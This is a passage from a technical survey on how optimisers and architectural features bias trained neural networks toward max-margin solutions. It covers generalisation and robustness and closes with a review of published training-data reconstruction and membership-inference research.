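| −0.7 | Slow | Considerably slower, as predicted | Largest |

The results for the intermediate regime were less clear than these averages suggest. At α = −0.3, the ℓ∞ margin rose throughout in some runs, dipped and recovered in others, and peaked then fell without recovering in the rest. The bias might appear later in training, or these networks might not meet the condition on the gradient.

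Gronich and Vardi tested the weighted Euclidean margin by estimating the weights ω from the end of one run and measuring the margin with those weights in all five runs with the same schedule. The run that supplied the weights had the largest margin at α = 0, as the theory predicts, but not at α = −0.7. The test compares that run only with the four others, so it does not show how close the run came to the largest possible weighted margin.

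A second experiment used ordinary starting weights, added biases, and compared ε = 0 with ε = 10^(−8). The two values of ε gave similar margins for most of training. Late in the runs with ε = 10^(−8), the Euclidean margin rose, and the ℓ∞ margin fell for α = −0.5 and −0.7. The slow schedule still had the largest ℓ∞ margin when training stopped, at a loss of around 10^(−10). At the losses that ordinary training reaches, the schedule can therefore still influence the classifier after ε begins to affect the steps.

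### Weight decay and single examples

AdamW adds weight decay to Adam by shrinking every weight by a fraction ηλ at each step. The decay reduces the size of weight j by ηλ|θⱼ|, while a typical Adam step changes it by at most about η, so no weight can stay much larger than 1/λ. According to Zhang and colleagues, Xie and Li proved in 2024 that if AdamW with ε = 0 converges, its limit is a KKT point of the problem of minimising the loss subject to a bound on the ℓ∞ norm of the weights.

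This is the effect of an explicit penalty, and the weights stay finite. But for a linear classifier with the exponential loss, minimising the loss subject to an ℓ∞ bound of 1/λ leads to the ℓ∞ max-margin solution as λ tends to zero. With n examples, the normalised margin is at most λ ln n below the maximum.

Batch size can also change which margin Adam maximizes. In *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data*, Baek, Song and Yun (2025) constructed datasets on which a linear classifier trained by Adam on one example per step converges to the Euclidean max-margin classifier instead of the ℓ∞ one. In this setting, the second-moment estimate averages the squared gradients of single examples, whereas full-batch Adam squares the combined gradient. If every input has only +1 and −1 entries, for instance, a single example gives all the weights gradients of the same size. The denominator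 is then the same for every weight, so Adam only rescales the momentum.

For general datasets, Baek and colleagues analysed an approximation of Adam for β₂ close to 1. This approximation maximises the margin in a data-dependent Mahalanobis norm, which is a Euclidean norm after a linear change of coordinates. Signum, which uses no second-moment estimate, kept its ℓ∞ bias in their setting.

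## Biases, skip connections, normalisation and attention

Most of the theorems for deep networks assume homogeneity, which few networks in practical use have. Multiplying every weight by c in two small networks shows why:

cv·max(0, cwx) + cb = c²·v max(0, wx) + c·b

cv·(x + cwx) = c·vx + c²·vwx

The first network has an output bias b, and the second has a skip connection. Scaling all the parameters by c multiplies one term of each network's output by c² and the other by c. The networks are therefore not homogeneous, so Euler's theorem doesn't apply, and the proof that the smoothed margin grows no longer works because it relies on that theorem.

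### Sums of parts with different degrees

Nacson and colleagues studied networks that are sums of homogeneous parts, each with its own weights and degree. Their results for these networks concern the regularisation path, not gradient descent. To produce an output of m, a part of degree α needs weights with a norm of about m^(1/α). For large m, this norm is much larger for parts of low degree, so to first order the path minimises the norm of the lowest-degree part, regardless of the norms of the others.

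For the model f = w x₁ + u² x₂ and the positive example (1, 1), the parameters of smallest Euclidean norm that give an output of m > ½ have w = ½ and u² = m − ½. Gradient flow from w = 0 and u = 1 instead follows w = ½ ln u, so w keeps growing, but its share of the output tends to zero.

An ensemble of ReLU networks of different depths therefore discards the shallowest one if the others can classify the data. Nacson and colleagues call this surprising, because deeper networks are usually harder to train. They conjecture that the path then discards the next shallowest unnecessary network, and so on.

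The same effect produces a support vector machine with an unpenalised intercept. In the classifier w·x + b², the intercept has degree 2 and w has degree 1, so the path minimises ‖w‖² alone. Replacing b² with a product b₁b₂ would allow negative intercepts as well as positive ones. The analysis does not cover parts that share weights, such as the layers of a residual network.

### Weights that scale at different rates

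Kunin, Yamamura and colleagues (2022), in *The Asymmetric Maximum Margin Bias of Quasi-Homogeneous Neural Networks*, allow shared weights. They call a network quasi-homogeneous if there are rates λᵢ ≥ 0, not all zero, such that multiplying every weight θᵢ by c^λᵢ multiplies the output by c. In a homogeneous network of degree L, every rate is 1/L.

| Network | Rates | Highest-rate weights |
|---|---|---|
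| w x₁ + u² x₂ | 1 for w, ½ for u | w |
| v max(0, wx + a) + b | 1 for b, ½ for v, w and a | b |
| Normalised hidden layers, linear output layer | 1 for the output layer, 0 for the rest | Output layer |

Kunin and colleagues proved that the limit of gradient flow with the exponential loss, suitably rescaled, is a KKT point of the problem of minimising the norm of only the highest-rate weights, subject to the usual margin constraints. As c grows, these weights become much larger than the others and dominate the norm. In the image classifier ResNet-18, the highest-rate weights are the weights and biases of the last layer.

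The theorem adds two assumptions to those of Lyu and Li. The first is that the weights converge after each is divided by its own power of c. This fails for the skip network v(x + wx) if v has rate 1 and w has rate 0, because v² − (1 + w)² stays constant, which makes w grow with v. The second is that the network cannot classify the data without its highest-rate weights, such as an output bias.

Minimising only part of the norm can produce a fragile classifier. Kunin and colleagues consider two balls of radius r with centres at μ and −μ, one for each class. Suppose that μ = (0.866, 0.5) and that the classifier has a single weight for the first coordinate and a product of several weights for the second. Their formulas give these distances from the decision boundary to the balls:

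| Radius r | Homogeneous classifier | Quasi-homogeneous classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.100 | 0.098 |
| 0.6 | 0.400 | 0.295 |
| 0.51 | 0.490 | 0.151 |
| 0.501 | 0.499 | 0.053 |

Smaller balls are easier to separate, but the quasi-homogeneous boundary lies closer to them, because training uses the second coordinate as much as the data allow. Below r = 0.5, the second coordinate alone is enough to separate them, and the theorem no longer applies. In a three-dimensional simulation, the highest-rate weight then dropped out, and the same pattern began again with the next highest. Kunin and colleagues conjecture that this happens generally.

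### Networks that are nearly homogeneous

*Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* takes a different approach, which also covers activation functions that are not homogeneous. A network is near-homogeneous of degree M if Euler's theorem holds up to an error of lower order:

|θ·∇f − M f| ≤ p′(‖θ‖),

where p is a polynomial of degree at most M with non-negative coefficients. The output and its gradient must also grow no faster than ‖θ‖^M and ‖θ‖^(M−1). For v max(0, wx) + b with M = 2, the left side is |b|, which is at most ‖θ‖.

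At large weights, such a network resembles a homogeneous one, called its homogenisation:

f_H(θ; x) = lim f(rθ; x)/r^M as r → ∞.

In the example, f_H = v max(0, wx), which has no bias. In general, f and f_H differ by at most P(‖θ‖), where P is a polynomial of degree at most M − 1 that depends on p. In the example, P(‖θ‖) = ‖θ‖.

The late phase now begins when the total exponential loss R falls below e^(−P(‖θ‖)). For the example at norm 10, this is about 0.000045, whereas a homogeneous network needs only R < 1. Below the threshold, every training example has an output above P(‖θ‖), so f_H also classifies every example correctly. From then on, gradient flow increases the modified margin

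(ln(1/R) − P(‖θ‖))/‖θ‖^M.

The loss and the norm then change at the same rates as in a homogeneous network, and the weights converge in direction. If the network is smooth enough, the limit is a KKT point of the max-margin problem for f_H. The relative gap between the modified and normalised margins can shrink as slowly as (ln t)^(−1/M), compared with 1/ln t for a homogeneous network.

The qualifying components include:

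- linear layers with biases, convolutions, and average and max-pooling;
- ReLU, leaky ReLU, Softplus, GELU and Swish activations, and their whole-number powers;
- skip connections around qualifying blocks.

A ResNet without batch normalisation is near-homogeneous, and its degree equals its number of layers, which ranges from 18 to 152 in the standard versions. Its homogenisation drops the skip connections and every bias after the first layer, because these contribute terms of lower degree.

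The KKT result applies to fewer networks than the results on margin growth and directional convergence. Its smoothness condition requires f_H to be continuously differentiable. This excludes ReLU, as well as GELU and Softplus, whose homogenisation is ReLU. Squared versions of these activations qualify.

It is also unclear how often training reaches the threshold. If f_H can classify the data correctly with some weights, scaling those weights up enough satisfies the condition, but this doesn't show that gradient descent reaches such weights. The paper proves that it reaches them for a two-layer leaky ReLU network with skip connections, starting from zero on symmetric, linearly separable data. For a 50-layer ResNet, P can have degree 49, so the required loss may be extremely small.

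The near-homogeneous theorem and the one by Kunin and colleagues cover complementary cases for the networks w x₁ + u² x₂ and v max(0, wx) + b. The near-homogeneous theorem requires f_H to classify the data, so classification must be possible without w in the first network or b in the second. For the first network, it then shows that w becomes negligible, as both earlier papers predicted. For smooth definable networks, the 2026 theorem on directional convergence by Do and colleagues needs neither condition, but it does not identify the limit.

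### Batch normalisation

Batch normalisation subtracts the mean of a unit's output over a batch of examples and divides by the standard deviation. The length of the unit's incoming weights then has no effect, and a separate trainable scale γ takes its place. For a linear classifier, full batches and inputs with mean zero, the output is

f(x) = γ (w·x)/‖w‖_Σ, where ‖w‖_Σ² is the average of (w·xᵢ)².

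The denominator is the root mean square of the outputs w·xᵢ. The smallest of several numbers cannot exceed their root mean square, so the margin is at most γ, and it equals γ only if every example is classified correctly with an output of the same magnitude. Moving one example further from the boundary increases the denominator, which shrinks the normalised outputs of the rest.

Cao, Zou and colleagues proved in *The Implicit Bias of Batch Normalization in Linear Models* (2023) that gradient descent with the logistic loss on a batch-normalised linear model converges to a classifier with a uniform margin, meaning the same margin on every training example. They assume that such a classifier exists, which is almost always true when the inputs have at least as many coordinates as there are examples. The starting weights and the step size must also be small.

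Suppose the positive examples are (1, 0) and (3, 1), and the negative ones are (−1, 0) and (−3, −1). Without normalisation, training converges to the direction (1, 0), and the nearest example lies at distance 1 from the boundary. With batch normalisation, it converges to (1, −2), and all four examples lie at distance 0.447. Fitting the labels ±1 by least squares gives this same classifier. Batch normalisation maximises the margin relative to a norm that depends on the data, which can more than halve the Euclidean margin.

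Convergence is much faster than for ordinary logistic regression. The average squared difference between the examples' margins falls at least as fast as exp(−c ln² t), where c is larger for smaller starting weights. The loss still falls like 1/t.

Cao and colleagues extended the result to a linear convolutional network with one filter, in which training equalises the outputs of all patches in all examples. Least squares without normalisation does not equalise them. Cao and colleagues also constructed two learning problems in which the patch-wise uniform classifier has better test accuracy than the max-margin classifier.

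In deeper networks, if the length of a weight vector has no effect on the output, the gradient for those weights is perpendicular to the vector. Gradient flow therefore keeps the length constant, but each finite step of gradient descent increases it. Kunin and colleagues note that this increase could change the conclusion of their theorem, which covers only gradient flow.

### Weight normalisation

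Weight normalisation separates length from direction without using the data. The standard version writes each unit's incoming weight vector as w = γv/‖v‖ and trains γ and v. An exponential version writes w = e^α v/‖v‖ instead. If ‖v‖ starts at 1, Morwani and Ramaswamy (2020), in *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent for Weight Normalized Smooth Homogeneous Neural Nets*, showed that the exponential version follows

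dw/dt = −‖w‖² ∇R,

where ∇R is the gradient with respect to w. This is gradient flow with a learning rate of ‖w‖² for each unit, so units with large weights grow faster. In the standard version, only the part of the motion that changes the direction of w gets the factor ‖w‖².

This difference changes which norm training minimises. For units whose weights keep a positive share of the total norm, the standard version makes the length of each unit's weight vector proportional to the length of its gradient. This is the stationarity condition for ½Σ‖w‖², the same as without normalisation. The exponential version makes the two lengths inversely proportional, which is the stationarity condition for Σ ln‖w‖. Because the logarithm is concave in ‖w‖, this favours solutions with few active units.

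When a network with one exponentially normalised weight per coordinate is trained on the positive example (2, 1), its weights obey the same equations as the chains of the earlier three-layer diagonal network, so one weight again outgrows the other. The direction (1, 2), the boundary between the two outcomes, is an unstable stationary point of Σ ln‖w‖. Morwani and Ramaswamy trained such a network from five starting points, and each run moved towards one of the axes.

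They also trained ReLU networks with 20 hidden units on the XOR problem, which needs at least four. The exponentially normalised network used exactly four, while the network without normalisation used all 20. On MNIST, the exponentially normalised network kept more of its test accuracy after pruning, but only once the training loss was very low.

Their theorems assume that the loss tends to zero, that the weights and the relative losses of the examples converge, and that the limiting margin is positive. Lyu and Li's KKT theorem does not remove these assumptions for the standard version, although their result on margin growth still applies. Under gradient flow, v keeps its length while γ grows, so the limiting direction of (γ, v) has v = 0, where v/‖v‖ is undefined.

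### Attention as a competition between tokens

A transformer represents its input as a sequence of vectors called tokens. An attention layer compares a query vector with each token's key vector and passes the results through the softmax function, which turns them into positive weights that add up to 1. The layer's output is the weighted average of the tokens' value vectors.

*Max-Margin Token Selection in Attention Mechanism* (Tarzanagh, Li and colleagues, 2023) analyses the simplest model, in which training changes only a query vector p. Each token t has a fixed key kₜ and a fixed score, which is the label times the output the network would produce from that token alone. The loss is lowest when all attention goes to the token with the highest score. No finite p achieves this, so p can grow without limit, as in classification.

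Suppose a single sequence has one token with score 1 and two with score 0. Let d₁ and d₂ be the best token's key minus each of the other two keys. The label times the output is then

1/(1 + e^(−p·d₁) + e^(−p·d₂)).

Gradient flow lowers the sum of the two exponentials, which is the exponential loss of a linear classifier with positive examples d₁ and d₂. So p follows the same path as that classifier's weights, but at a different speed. If d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (0, 2), the direction of p converges to (1, ½), as in the earlier linear problem.

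With many sequences, the max-margin problem is to find the shortest p for which p·(k_best − kₜ) ≥ 1 for every other token t in every sequence. The exponential tail comes from the softmax, so the training loss does not need one. Even the loss −u, where u is the label times the output, leads to the same problem.

Gradient descent does not always select the best token. Take a sequence whose keys are the numbers −1, 0 and 1, with scores 1, 0 and 0.5. From p = 0, training sends p to −∞ and selects the token with score 1. From any p above about 1.005, it sends p to +∞ and selects the token with score 0.5. At such a starting point, the best token's attention weight is already much smaller, so the selected token only needs a higher score than the token with key 0. Tarzanagh and colleagues proved that gradient descent converges to such locally optimal solutions when p starts close enough to their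 direction and with a large enough norm. They guarantee convergence to the global solution from any start only for a single sequence in which all tokens other than the best one have equal scores.

### Separate key and query matrices

*Transformers as Support Vector Machines* (Tarzanagh, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaces p with trainable key and query matrices K and Q, whose product W = KQᵀ determines the attention weights. The max-margin problem minimises the Frobenius norm of W if training updates W directly, and the nuclear norm if it updates K and Q separately. The nuclear norm is the sum of the singular values, and minimising it favours low rank. Adding a second layer to a linear network with several outputs changes the norm in the same way.

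The proof for separate matrices covers the regularisation path, which gradient descent matched in experiments. For the merged matrix, Tarzanagh and colleagues proved that gradient descent converges to locally optimal directions, and to the globally optimal one under further conditions on the path. In 500 random problems with five sequences of five tokens, the share of runs that reached the global solution approached 100% as the tokens' dimension grew. They conjecture when this happens but do not prove it.

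Both papers mostly use a fixed linear output head. A nonlinear head can require a mixture of tokens. For this case, Tarzanagh and colleagues propose that one part of W grows and selects a set of tokens, while another part stays finite and sets their proportions. The proposal predicted their experimental results well but has no general proof.

Many theoretical papers merge K and Q into their product for convenience. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) examines when this is harmless, using a Bayesian model in which K and Q have random weights. Keeping them separate acts like a squared Frobenius penalty on the product's small singular values and a nuclear-norm penalty on its large ones. Merging makes little difference when the key dimension is much larger than the token dimension, but in transformers it is usually smaller. The singular values also grow without limit in the max-margin setting,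 so the nuclear norm is the more relevant penalty there.

### From one attention layer to a transformer

Later work relaxes some of these restrictions but usually introduces others. *Attention with Trained Embeddings Provably Selects Important Tokens* (2025) trains the token vectors as well as the query token. *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions* (2026) trains the values together with the attention scores, but treats the scores as free parameters instead of computing them from keys and queries. In that model, gradient flow concentrates the attention on few tokens even when a more uniform distribution could produce the same predictions. The paper connects this to attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a large share of the attention in trained transformers.

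*Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026) studies a minimal attention model that must find a matching token and copy the associated content. The model is trained with the squared loss, for which finite solutions may exist. Under technical assumptions, the merged key-query matrix still diverges along a max-margin direction Ŵ, and its norm grows like ½‖Ŵ‖ ln t. The factor of ½ arises because, at margin m, the correct token lacks about e^(−m) of the attention. The slope of the squared error with respect to m is then about e^(−2m), so m grows like ½ ln t.

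Attention is much easier to analyse without softmax. In *Transformers are almost optimal metalearners for linear classification* (2025), each training example is a small classification task, and the network's output is linear in a merged weight matrix. The theorem of Soudry and colleagues therefore applies directly, and no solutions are only locally optimal.

A full transformer stacks many multi-head attention layers, with other trainable layers between them, and adds skip connections and normalisation. The near-homogeneous theory can handle many layers trained together, including attention that is linear or replaces softmax with ReLU. It excludes softmax and normalisation because their outputs stay bounded however large the weights become. Any network with a linear output layer is formally quasi-homogeneous, with rate 1 for that layer and 0 for all earlier layers. However, the theorem of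 Kunin and colleagues requires the weights in those earlier layers to converge to finite values, and in the token-selection results the key and query weights go to infinity.

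## What the theory predicts about trained networks

If training brings a network's weights close to a KKT point of the max-margin problem, the KKT conditions should have visible consequences for the network's accuracy on new examples, its resistance to small changes in the input, and how much its weights reveal about the training set. Researchers have tested all three, with mixed results.

### How a margin enters a generalisation bound

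Take a linear classifier with a weight vector of length 1 that has a margin of at least γ on n independently drawn training examples, with inputs of length at most R. For a γ fixed in advance, a standard bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

test error ≤ 2R/(γ√n) + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

The first term compares the margin with the average margin the classifier could achieve on random labels. If the labels σᵢ are coin flips, the average of σᵢ(w·xᵢ) is at most the length of Σσᵢxᵢ divided by n, which is typically no more than R/√n. A margin much larger than R/√n is therefore unlikely to arise by chance. With R = 1, n = 10,000 and γ = 0.1, the first term is 0.2. Bounds for homogeneous networks have a similar form, with the normalised margin in place of γ and extra factors that depend on the architecture.

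A larger margin lowers this upper bound on the test error, but the error itself may be far below the bound and may rise as the bound falls. In Lyu and Li's long MNIST run, for example, the normalised margin grew about twentyfold but test accuracy did not improve.

### Fitting wrong labels without harm

The bound is sometimes vacuous. Suppose the n inputs are orthogonal and all have length R. The max-margin classifier is then w = Σyᵢxᵢ/R², and its normalised margin is R/√n for any labels, correct or random. This makes the first term of the bound 2.

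The KKT conditions describe more than the size of the margin. Here they make the classifier an equally weighted sum of the labelled examples, which can average out labelling mistakes. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Classifiers and Leaky ReLU Networks* (Frei, Vardi, Bartlett and Srebro, 2023) proves that when the inputs are nearly orthogonal, every KKT point classifies like a nearly uniform average of the examples. In several settings this implies benign overfitting, meaning that the classifier fits noisy training labels perfectly and still does well on new examples.

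A rough calculation with 100 inputs of a million coordinates each shows how a classifier can fit wrong labels and still predict well. Each input is its true label times a fixed vector of length 20, plus standard Gaussian noise in each coordinate, and 10 of the 100 training labels are wrong. The classifier is the sum of the inputs, each multiplied by its given label. On a training example, the example's own term contributes about 1,000,000 towards its given label, while the other 99 together contribute about 32,000 towards the true label, with a standard deviation of about 10,000. The classifier therefore fits all 100 labels, including the wrong ones. A new example has no term of its own in the sum, so its score towards the true label averages about 32,000, with the same standard deviation. That average is more than three standard deviations above zero, so the classifier errs on fewer than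 one new example in a thousand.

The result requires far more coordinates than examples. For instance, it does not apply to the full MNIST training set, because 60,000 images with 784 pixels each cannot all be close to orthogonal to one another.

### Accuracy without a matching change in margin

In the sparse-data experiments in *Flavors of Margin*, coordinate descent's advantage seemed to come mainly from early training. In another experiment, switching to sign descent after gradient descent had fitted the training data reduced the final ℓ₁ margin, and test accuracy stayed about the same or fell slightly. From results across 20 random starts, the paper concludes that larger margins alone are unlikely to account for large gains in accuracy.

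A second experiment trained two-layer networks to distinguish two MNIST digits. With Adam at its default stability constant, the ℓ∞ margin first increased, then fell while the Euclidean margin slowly rose. The theory predicts this change of bias, but it began only once the loss was below about 10⁻⁷, long after training and test accuracy had levelled off.

### When late training makes a classifier worse

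Braun, Hashimoto and Imaizumi (2026), in *Overfitting of Spectral Gradient Descent*, found a setting where the late bias has a large effect that depends on what there is to memorise. Each input is a matrix, X = yS + Z. The signal S is common to all examples. Each example also has its own shortcut, Z = λuvᵀ, which is useless for prediction but lets the classifier memorise a wrong label. In the collapsed version, all the shortcuts share one v, and in the dispersed version, each has its own random u and v.

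In one experiment, linear classifiers were trained on 100 examples, with each training label flipped with probability 45%. The signal had rank one and the shortcut vectors had 100,000 coordinates. With collapsed shortcuts, spectral descent (the idealised form of Muon) classified new examples almost perfectly, while gradient descent had accuracy close to chance. With dispersed shortcuts, gradient descent did much better than spectral descent.

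The reversal has two causes:

- A new example's shortcut interferes with those stored in the classifier. Two random shortcuts overlap by about 1/√D if they share v and by about 1/D if they do not, where D is the number of coordinates. Collapsed shortcuts therefore disturb gradient descent far more.
- Because spectral descent equalises the singular values of each step, collapsed shortcuts, which add up to a matrix of rank one, get no more weight than the signal. Dispersed shortcuts occupy 100 singular directions, and each gets as much weight as the signal.

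With dispersed shortcuts, longer training also removes most of the signal. The mislabelled examples gain weight in the gradient until, in the limit, their total weight equals that of the correctly labelled examples, and the two groups' contributions to the signal nearly cancel. Relative to the shortcut directions, the signal's coefficient is 1 after the first step. For this experiment's parameters, the leading term of Braun and colleagues' formula gives a limit of about 0.003. The first step already fits every training label, so stopping there would give a better classifier.

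The spectral max-margin problem can have many solutions here, with different test errors. Braun and colleagues therefore had to track each example's weight during training to determine which solution spectral descent selects.

### Why longer training can improve robustness

Suppose a network's weights have length 1 and its output changes by at most B when the input moves by a distance of 1. An example with output q on the correct side is then at least q/B from the decision boundary. We can rescale a homogeneous network's weights to length 1, so every training example is at least the normalised margin divided by B from the boundary. Lyu and Li used this argument to predict that longer training would improve robustness, and the networks they trained to extremely low losses withstood larger changes to MNIST images.

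*Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. It considers two-layer ReLU networks trained on n nearly orthogonal inputs of length √d, where d is the input dimension, with a substantial share of the data in each class. It proves that at every KKT point, a perturbation of length about √(d/n) can flip the prediction for any training example on the margin. The same perturbation works for all of these examples when subtracted from positive ones and added to negative ones. But a different two-layer network fits the same data and withstands perturbations of length about √d.

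Both results can hold, for example, with 100 orthogonal inputs of length 1, 50 in each class. Without biases, the network with the largest normalised margin needs only two hidden units, one pointing along the sum of the positive examples and the other along the sum of the negative ones. Another network gives each example its own hidden unit, which switches on only when the input's inner product with that example exceeds ½. This threshold is a first-layer bias, so the network is still homogeneous. B is at most ½ for both networks.

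| Network | Squared norm at margin 1 | Normalised margin | Guaranteed distance to boundary | Actual distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two shared units | 28.3 | 0.035 | 0.071 | 0.10 |
| One unit per example | 447 | 0.0022 | 0.0045 | 0.50 |

The network with one unit per example is five times as robust, although its normalised margin is about 16 times smaller. Sharing a unit among 50 examples needs much less weight than giving each its own, so margin maximisation favours shared units. But in the network with shared units, a small step against all the examples at once changes the output a lot, because every example contributes to the same two weight vectors.

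Training can therefore raise the guaranteed distance throughout a run and still end at a network much less robust than the best available. Lyu and Li compared stages of the same run, while Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir compared the network at the end of training with a different, more robust one.

Frei and the same three coauthors connected robustness with generalisation in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, also from 2023. Their data are d-dimensional and form k clusters whose centres are nearly orthogonal. A two-layer ReLU network trained by gradient flow generalises well to new points from these clusters, even when it has far more units than it needs. However, input changes of length about √(d/k) can fool it, while other networks exist that withstand changes of about √d. The proofs do not cover deeper networks or natural images, so they do not establish that the same mechanism makes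 ordinary image classifiers fragile.

### The weights as a sum of training examples

The KKT equation,

θ = Σ λᵢ yᵢ ∇f(θ; xᵢ),

has one term for each training example on the margin. In a two-layer ReLU network, the part of the gradient that belongs to hidden unit j is vⱼxᵢ if example i activates the unit and zero otherwise, where vⱼ is the unit's output weight. The unit's incoming weights are therefore

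wⱼ = vⱼ Σ λᵢ yᵢ xᵢ, summed over the examples that activate it.

If the inputs are images, each unit's incoming weights are a weighted sum of training images. Different units sum over different subsets, which gives an attacker many equations for the same unknown images.

Haim, Vardi and colleagues turned this into a method for recovering the training images in *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks* (2022). They kept the trained weights fixed and searched for the inputs and multipliers that bring the two sides of the KKT equation as close together as possible. A fully connected CIFAR-10 network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units has about 4.07 million weights, and each gives one equation. With 500 training images of 3,072 numbers each, plus their multipliers, there are fewer unknowns, about 1.54 million.

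The search recovered dozens of training images almost exactly, which is strong evidence that the KKT equation describes real networks at least approximately. The theory also predicts that an attacker can recover only examples on the margin, since the others do not appear in the equation. *Reconstructing Training Data From Real-World Models Trained with Transfer Learning* (Oz, Yehudai and colleagues, 2024) reports that reconstruction quality correlated strongly with how close the example was to the decision boundary.

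The original attack worked only on networks trained from small initial weights on at most 1,000 examples. *Reconstructing Training Data from Multiclass Neural Networks* (2023) extended it to several classes and 5,000 examples, and used weight decay instead of small initial weights. *Deconstructing Data Reconstruction* (2023) extended it to general losses and found that weight decay makes networks more vulnerable.

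A successful reconstruction attack on a network trained with weight decay is a privacy result, but it does not test the late-phase theorems. If training minimises the loss plus (μ/2)‖θ‖² and reaches a stationary point, then μθ equals the negative gradient of the loss. The weights are again a sum over training examples, but this follows from the explicit penalty and holds at finite weights for any differentiable loss.

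The same applies to the work of Oz and colleagues, who also used weight decay. They passed images through a large pretrained network and trained a small classifier on the resulting vectors of 768 numbers. From classifiers trained on 100 images, they recovered some of these vectors and converted them back into images of 224 by 224 pixels. Many resembled the originals in content, although the quality varied with the pretrained network. Earlier attacks had used the training set to pick out the good reconstructions from thousands of candidates. Oz and colleagues instead looked for clusters of similar candidates across repeated searches, which an attacker could do without seeing the training data.

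### When the equation has other solutions

*No Prior, No Leakage* (2025) proves that infinitely many datasets besides the true training set can satisfy the same KKT conditions, and that some can be arbitrarily far from it. Counting equations therefore does not guarantee that the training set is the only solution.

A construction for a two-layer ReLU network shows why. Suppose we replace a training example x with two examples, x + δ and x − δ, and give each one half of x's multiplier. If δ is perpendicular to the incoming weights of every unit, both new examples activate the same units as x and produce the same output. Their contributions to the weights add up to that of x, so every KKT condition still holds, however long δ is. Such a δ exists whenever the training inputs do not span the whole input space, because the incoming weights at a KKT point are linear combinations of those inputs.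 In MNIST, for example, δ can change a corner pixel that is black in every training image.

An attacker who knows that pixel values lie between 0 and 1 can rule out many of these alternatives. The equation is also more informative for some networks. *Data Reconstruction* (2026) proves that the examples on the margin can be recovered exactly from two-layer networks with polynomial activations of degree three or higher. Finding them still requires solving a difficult nonconvex problem.

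It is easier to check whether a known example was in the training set. In the earlier case of orthogonal inputs, the network outputs exactly 1 or −1 on each training example and close to 0 on a new input that is nearly orthogonal to all of them. Smorodinsky, Vardi and Safran, in *Provable Privacy Attacks on Trained Shallow Neural Networks*, proved that a test based on this difference works with high probability for two-layer ReLU networks on high-dimensional, nearly orthogonal data. When inputs are single numbers, they can construct a finite list of points, at least a constant fraction of which are training points. *ImpMIA* (2025) tests membership in practice by finding the examples in a pool that best satisfy the KKT equation. It notes that full reconstruction had been limited to datasets of a few thousand examples, and mostly to fully connected networks.

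### Does the optimiser change what leaks?

Other optimisers maximise other margins, so their KKT equations differ. *Which Optimizer Leaks Most?* (Habani, Refael and Lindenbaum, 2026) adapts the attack to each optimiser. Suppose the trained weights are (3, −3, 1). For the Euclidean margin, the sum over training examples must equal (3, −3, 1). For the ℓ∞ margin, the sum only has to have the form (a, −b, 0), with a and b non-negative and a + b = 3. The ℓ∞ equation therefore depends on which weights are largest and on their signs, but contains much less information about the other weights. For Muon's spectral margin, the equation depends on the leading singular vectors of each weight matrix.

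In one experiment, networks with two hidden layers were trained on 500 images, and the 30 best reconstructions were scored by structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images. Reconstructions scoring above 0.4 were treated as recognisable.

| Optimiser | MNIST, two classes | CIFAR-10, two classes | CIFAR-10, ten classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic gradient descent | 0.346 | 0.229 | 0.383 |
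| Muon | 0.431 | 0.551 | 0.534 |
| Adam | 0.249 | 0.138 | 0.207 |

For every optimiser, the recognisable reconstructions were of examples at or near the smallest margin, as the KKT conditions predict.

Muon's lead over stochastic gradient descent is partly due to how far the networks had been trained. When Habani and colleagues trained all the networks to a loss below 10⁻⁸ on 100 CIFAR-10 images, stochastic gradient descent scored 0.623 and Muon 0.698, but with 500 images the gap remained wide. The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of the spectral margin, because Muon updated only the matrices between hidden layers and stochastic gradient descent trained the input layer, where the sums of training images appear most directly.

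Adam's low scores held up across the dataset sizes and architectures they tried, but an attack that fails may simply be using the wrong equation. Habani and colleagues assumed that Adam maximises the ℓ∞ margin. Gronich and Vardi point out that under common learning-rate schedules it instead maximises a weighted Euclidean margin that depends on the history of the run. The KKT equation for that margin is

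√ωⱼ θⱼ = Σ λᵢ yᵢ ∂f(θ; xᵢ)/∂θⱼ for each weight j.

This equation involves the size of every weight with a nonzero ωⱼ, so an attacker could in principle learn as much from it as from the one for gradient descent. The attacker can't read the ωⱼ from the final weights alone, but could estimate them from a saved copy of Adam's running averages. Gronich and Vardi leave open whether an attack can exploit this bias.
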